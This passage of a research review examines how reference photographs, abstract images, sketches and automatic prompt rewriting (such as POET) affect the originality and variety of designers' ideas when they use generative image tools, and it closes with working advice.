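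The refinement stage is more informative about references. Among students who used photographs, the final designs scored 3.69 for originality with ChatGPT-4o and only 2.52 with Midjourney. Among students who used abstract paintings, the tools did not differ significantly, and the overall averages imply scores of about 3.8 and 3.6. Three of the four groups therefore scored about the same, and the group using Midjourney with photographs scored much lower. The other scores follow a similar pattern. Ge and Hou call ChatGPT-4o with photographs the best combination, but by these figures it was no better than ChatGPT-4o with paintings.

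One plausible explanation is that a literal photograph keeps an image-led tool's output close to what the photograph shows. These photographs showed the statues named in the brief, so they also added little that was new. A photograph of a theatre set or a flock of birds might have had a different effect.

### How one reference replaces a default

A reference image moves the pictures away from the model's default, but it also keeps them close to the reference. To see both effects in the invented office-chair example from the start of the report, suppose the model copies the base in a reference photograph 98% of the time and produces each of the other two kinds of base 1% of the time.

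| Input | Five-star base | Four legs | Cantilever | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.21 |
| Prompt and a photograph of a cantilever | 1% | 1% | 98% | 0.10 |
| Three photographs, one of each base, used in separate batches | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |

A single photograph changes which base dominates and reduces the variety even further. It does the same to features the designer didn't care about, such as the camera angle, especially at a high image weight. Three photographs give the greatest possible variety, but only because the designer had already thought of three kinds of base. The calculation covers only the pictures and leaves out ideas they might prompt. For example, a designer might see a cantilever and think of a chair that hangs from the ceiling.

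References could also affect how much designers differ from one another. *FocusGen* cites work by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made it less varied across people. If everyone in a studio relies on the same model's defaults, their chairs will probably look alike. If designers each brought their own photographs, they would be influenced in different ways, so references might widen the range across the studio even while narrowing each person's set. Ge and Hou's experiment couldn't detect this because they gave everyone in a group the same two pictures.

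### Abstract, rough and polished examples

Designers often hear that vague pictures are better for finding ideas and detailed ones for refining them, advice that Ge and Hou trace to experiments by Goldschmidt and Smolkov. Ge and Hou's own results support using vague pictures to find ideas, since the students with abstract paintings came up with more kinds of ideas and more original ones. But those students also copied more from the AI's pictures, so a vague reference doesn't prevent designers from fixating on the images the model generates from it.

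The quality of an example matters too. According to *Innovating with Generative AI*, when entrants in online design contests can see the leading submissions, average quality is higher but originality is much lower than when they can't. Someone who uses an award-winning chair as a reference is in a similar position to entrants who can see the leading submissions, and an image model makes it even easier to produce a close variation.

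Some tools deliberately make generated pictures rougher. *Inkspire* (Lin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turns AI pictures into faint, simplified sketches for designers to draw over. Designers rated it higher for inspiration and exploration than ordinary ControlNet, which returns finished pictures, and they made many more concept sketches with it. Inkspire also suggested analogies, though, so the rougher pictures may not fully explain these results.

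*Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026) came closest to testing whether visual input changes the breadth of designers' ideas. Nine design students each designed mascots for three apps, with 20 minutes per app. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 with text for one app, a drawing for another, and a drawing plus a few descriptive tags for the third. They then sketched their own ideas on paper, and two experts sorted the sketches into clusters without knowing which method the students had used.

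The students made 55 sketches with text, 68 with drawings, and 54 with drawings and tags. The average variety score was 0.22 with text and 0.02 lower with drawings, but the 89% interval for the difference runs from 0.13 lower to 0.08 higher. Drawings could therefore have cut variety by more than half or raised it by more than a third. Adding tags seems to have reduced originality slightly, from 0.79 to 0.73.

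The experiment had only nine students, too few to settle the question. It also changed both the input and the visual style, because a hidden prompt made the pictures based on drawings look like rough coloured-pencil sketches. A designer's own drawing is also an unlikely source of variety, since it contains an idea the designer already has.

The students rated drawing alone clearly lower than text for exploration and enjoyment, and most preferred text prompts, but the clusters showed no clear difference in the range of their sketches. A designer's sense of having explored widely is therefore weak evidence that they did.

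### Drawing on the picture gives control

Visual input has a clearer benefit once the designer knows what to change. In *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, Park, George and colleagues (2026) had 17 professional designers and 13 design students edit generated pictures using typed instructions, pen marks such as arrows and circles, and both together. With each method, participants made seven kinds of edit, such as adding an object or changing a pattern, to match a target picture.

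Pen marks were faster than text for changing an object's position, size or orientation. Turning an object took 17 seconds of input on average with the pen and 30 with text. The times did not differ significantly for adding objects, changing shapes or adding patterns. On a seven-point scale, participants rated support for step-by-step refinement at 4.8 with text, 5.8 with pen marks and 6.2 with both. When they could choose, 27 of the 30 used both to add an object, usually drawing where it should go and typing what it was. One designer said it was easier to write "golden retriever" than to draw one.

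These results are about control, since everyone was working towards the same target picture and variety would have counted as failure. In a separate 15-minute task, participants made and edited pictures of their own choice, but Park, George and colleagues used it to study how people refined their pictures, not how many different ideas they had. Nobody rated the finished pictures. The comparison also slightly favours the pen, because participants in the text condition had to select the area to edit with a mouse.

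A language model interpreted the pen marks and wrote a description of the edit, which the image generator then carried out. In this system at least, drawing helped because it made spatial changes easier for people to express, not because the generator needed a picture.

### Image inputs in Midjourney and image search

There is little evidence about how designers use image inputs when nobody tells them to. At one design hackathon, 20 industrial design students used Midjourney to invent products that would help people survive forest fires. Researchers compared the logs of the two students whose opinions of the tool differed most. One used 19 image prompts among 161 requests, moved between designs for bags, jackets and hoods, and felt that the tool supported creativity. The other made 179 requests with no image prompts, spent much of the time changing small areas of similar handheld devices,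 and felt confined.

The first student also changed the written prompts more and used a wider range of commands, so the image prompts may not explain the difference. Judging by the log, this student seems to have used image prompts mostly late in each phase, after settling on a direction and before moving to the next subject. The changes of subject seem to have come from new wording.

Designers also search for existing references. In *GenAI and Search Tools in Design Education*, Xia, Qi and Jin (2026) compared this with generating images. They had 45 industrial design students design a wooden toy to train older people's memory and thinking. Fifteen used Pinterest, fifteen used Midjourney and fifteen had no tool. After 160 minutes, each student handed in one annotated sketch, and ten experts rated the sketches without knowing who had used what.

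Midjourney users had the highest ratings for originality but the lowest for usability and feasibility. Pinterest users had the highest ratings for usability and feasibility, and they also rated higher for originality than the students without a tool. The Pinterest users borrowed more literally than the Midjourney users, sometimes coming close to imitation, and often copied a picture's colours as well.

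In the process records, Pinterest users kept refining their search terms and drew on many pictures, while Midjourney users tried few prompts and relied heavily on single results. This complicates the usual view of AI as the tool for broad exploration. Xia and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Midjourney "expanded divergent thinking". Their ratings support a narrower claim, that the sketches Midjourney users handed in were more original. Because each student handed in only one sketch, the ratings can't show how many kinds of toy each student considered.

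The Friedman test they used is also designed for repeated ratings by the same people. It presumably shows that the ten experts tended to rank the three groups in the same order, which is weaker than showing that another 45 students would produce the same result. The earlier avatar experiment compared the two kinds of tool on several sketches per person and found no clear difference in variety.

### Recombining references

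Some researchers have built tools meant to stop a reference from dominating the result. *CreativeConnect* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extracts each picture's layout and keywords for its subject, pose and mood, and suggests related keywords. The designer selects a few keywords, a language model writes three scenes that combine them, and an image generator draws the scenes as simple line sketches. For example, a picture of Santa Claus and one of a whale might lead to a sketch of a whale pulling a sled.

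Sixteen people with design or art training spent 30 minutes planning a children's book cover with CreativeConnect and another 30 minutes planning a second cover with a simpler tool. Both tools came with ten reference pictures, a language model and the same image generator, so the comparison isolates the effect of CreativeConnect's keywords and recombination fairly well. Participants drew an average of 5.6 sketches with CreativeConnect and 5.1 with the simpler tool, and rated their own creativity at 5.4 and 4.2 out of 7, respectively.

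Two experts saw less of a difference, rating the diversity of the ideas at 4.8 with the tool and 4.6 without it. Their creativity ratings (4.9 and 4.3) did not differ significantly either. With 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but the diversity ratings show little sign of one.

Choi, Hong and colleagues suggest that CreativeConnect prevents fixation on the references. When participants picked their most creative sketch, five traced it to a reference picture after using CreativeConnect, compared with eight after using the simpler tool. But nine traced it to a generated picture or description after using CreativeConnect, compared with five after using the simpler tool. Participants may simply have fixated on the AI's output instead of the references.

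Twelve of the 16 participants preferred line sketches to finished pictures. One said that finished artworks from Pinterest made it hard not to copy the artist's style. But both tools produced sketches, so the experiment didn't test whether sketches led to more varied ideas than finished pictures.

*AIdeation* (Wang, Lu and Ponsa Campanyà, 2025) presents a similar system for people who design environments for films and games. It turns a brief, a picture or both into a range of illustrated ideas, links the elements of each idea to an image search, and lets the designer blend in what they find. Sixteen professionals used a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference, to compare it with their usual way of working. They preferred AIdeation for creativity (5.6) and for producing varied ideas efficiently (5.4), and rated quality about the same (4.3).

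Eight of these designers then used AIdeation in commercial projects at four studios for a week. The system generated 1,092 ideas, and the designers used 60 of them according to the paper's text, or 70 according to its table. The designers estimated that the work took 25%, 57% and 60% less time than usual at three studios and 25% more at the fourth, where the client had already given detailed specifications. Two studios kept using the system afterwards.

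This is good evidence that professionals found the system useful, but its effect on variety is less certain. Some participants said that Pinterest gave them more diverse and surprising material. Others noticed the model's defaults in the images, including stereotypical results and scenes that were "consistently symmetrical". One wanted to keep a layout but complained that it changed whenever they combined references. AIdeation generated its images with DALL-E 3, so newer models may be better at preserving layouts.

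Peng, Mackay and Koch (2026) propose a more selective way to use references in *Design Generative AI for Practitioners*. Their DesignPrompt tool separates a request into pictures, colours and descriptive tags, so a designer can keep the colours fixed while changing everything else. They point out that designers make variations deliberately to explore the options, whereas an image tool may produce one just by starting from different random noise. The argument is sensible, but their paper doesn't measure whether designers who work this way explore more widely.

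### Varying the prompt automatically

A designer can also widen the range of pictures without a reference. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POET*, automate this by looking for whatever a model keeps repeating. POET generates ten pictures from the user's prompt, then searches for words that describe what they have in common. It does this by minimising

L = 1 − similarity(words, pictures)

where CLIP measures the similarity. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", the words it found included "experienced beard apostle writing", because the model kept drawing bearded old men with manuscripts.

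GPT-4o then rewrites the prompt with alternatives, such as a young Egyptian woman or a sculptor. POET scores each new prompt by

F = [match(picture, original prompt) − match(picture, shared features)] + λ · similarity(new prompt, original prompt)

The part in brackets favours pictures that fit the request without showing the usual features. A higher λ keeps the new prompt closer to the old one.

Han and colleagues tested POET with FLUX.1-dev on 1,000 prompts. The average difference between pictures from the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.24 to 0.48. Rewriting the prompts without first finding the features the pictures shared raised it to 0.41, so most of the gain came from the rewriting alone.

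In a separate study, 28 people rated on a seven-point scale how different the pictures in each pair were. POET's pairs scored 2.3 points higher for game characters and about 3 points higher for interiors. (The paper reports 0.7 for interiors, but in its statistical model that number is added to the 2.3.) When the same people wrote their own prompts, they rated their satisfaction with POET's pictures 0.6 points higher. They also stopped 0.86 rounds earlier on average, though that difference was not statistically significant. With a version that learned their preferences, they stopped 1.35 rounds earlier, which was significant.

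Fewer rounds are convenient but don't show wider exploration, since someone who finds a satisfying picture sooner may look at fewer alternatives. Han and colleagues didn't ask participants to design anything of their own afterwards, so the effect on participants' ideas is unknown. Some defaults also persisted. One participant told the system not to use only Superman as an example and still got Superman-like heroes.

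*FocusGen* argues that tools like this help designers explore the options they know they are missing, but not the ones they haven't thought of. That criticism seems too strong for POET, which found the bearded men without anyone asking about beards. But its alternatives come from GPT-4o, so they also reflect that model's tendencies.

### Working practices

Sketching a few ideas before looking at any pictures makes sense, because people in the avatar experiment copied less of the example when they had no pictures to consult. The experiment didn't test whether people who sketch first copy less when they look at pictures later.

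Designers who use references will probably get more variety from several dissimilar pictures in separate batches than from one favourite. This follows from how a reference shifts the model's probabilities, but none of these experiments tested it on designers' own ideas. The students who combined Midjourney with photographs of the statues did poorly, which is a reason to choose references from outside the subject of the brief. Blending references is worth trying when ideas run out, since CreativeConnect's users drew about half a sketch more per session, but its experts saw no clear gain in diversity.

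The scores in Ge and Hou's experiment suggest that abstract reference images suit the early stage of design better than literal ones. But the students who used abstract references also copied the AI's pictures more, so a designer who starts with an abstract reference still needs to look at more than one result. Asking for rough line drawings instead of finished renders takes little effort and is popular with designers, but there is no good evidence yet that it widens their range of ideas.

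POET's basic method also works by hand. A designer can generate ten pictures, note what they have in common and ask for something else, perhaps with a language model suggesting the alternatives. Han and colleagues showed that this makes the pictures more varied, but did not show that it does the same for the designer's own ideas.

Once a designer has a clear direction, drawing arrows and circles on the picture is a quick way to move, turn or resize things, with a few words added to describe materials and style. Park, George and colleagues' results support this for editing with the tools available in 2025. Searching for images of comparable real products is also useful at about this stage. In Xia and colleagues' study, the Pinterest users produced the most feasible designs, although they were all students working on a single toy.

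Before finishing, a designer can compare the sketches with every picture that went into them, including the references, and list the features they share. Ge and Hou's judges compared sketches only with the AI's pictures, so they would have missed anything a student copied directly from a photograph. Some shared features will be there for good reason, and the designer can try changing the rest.
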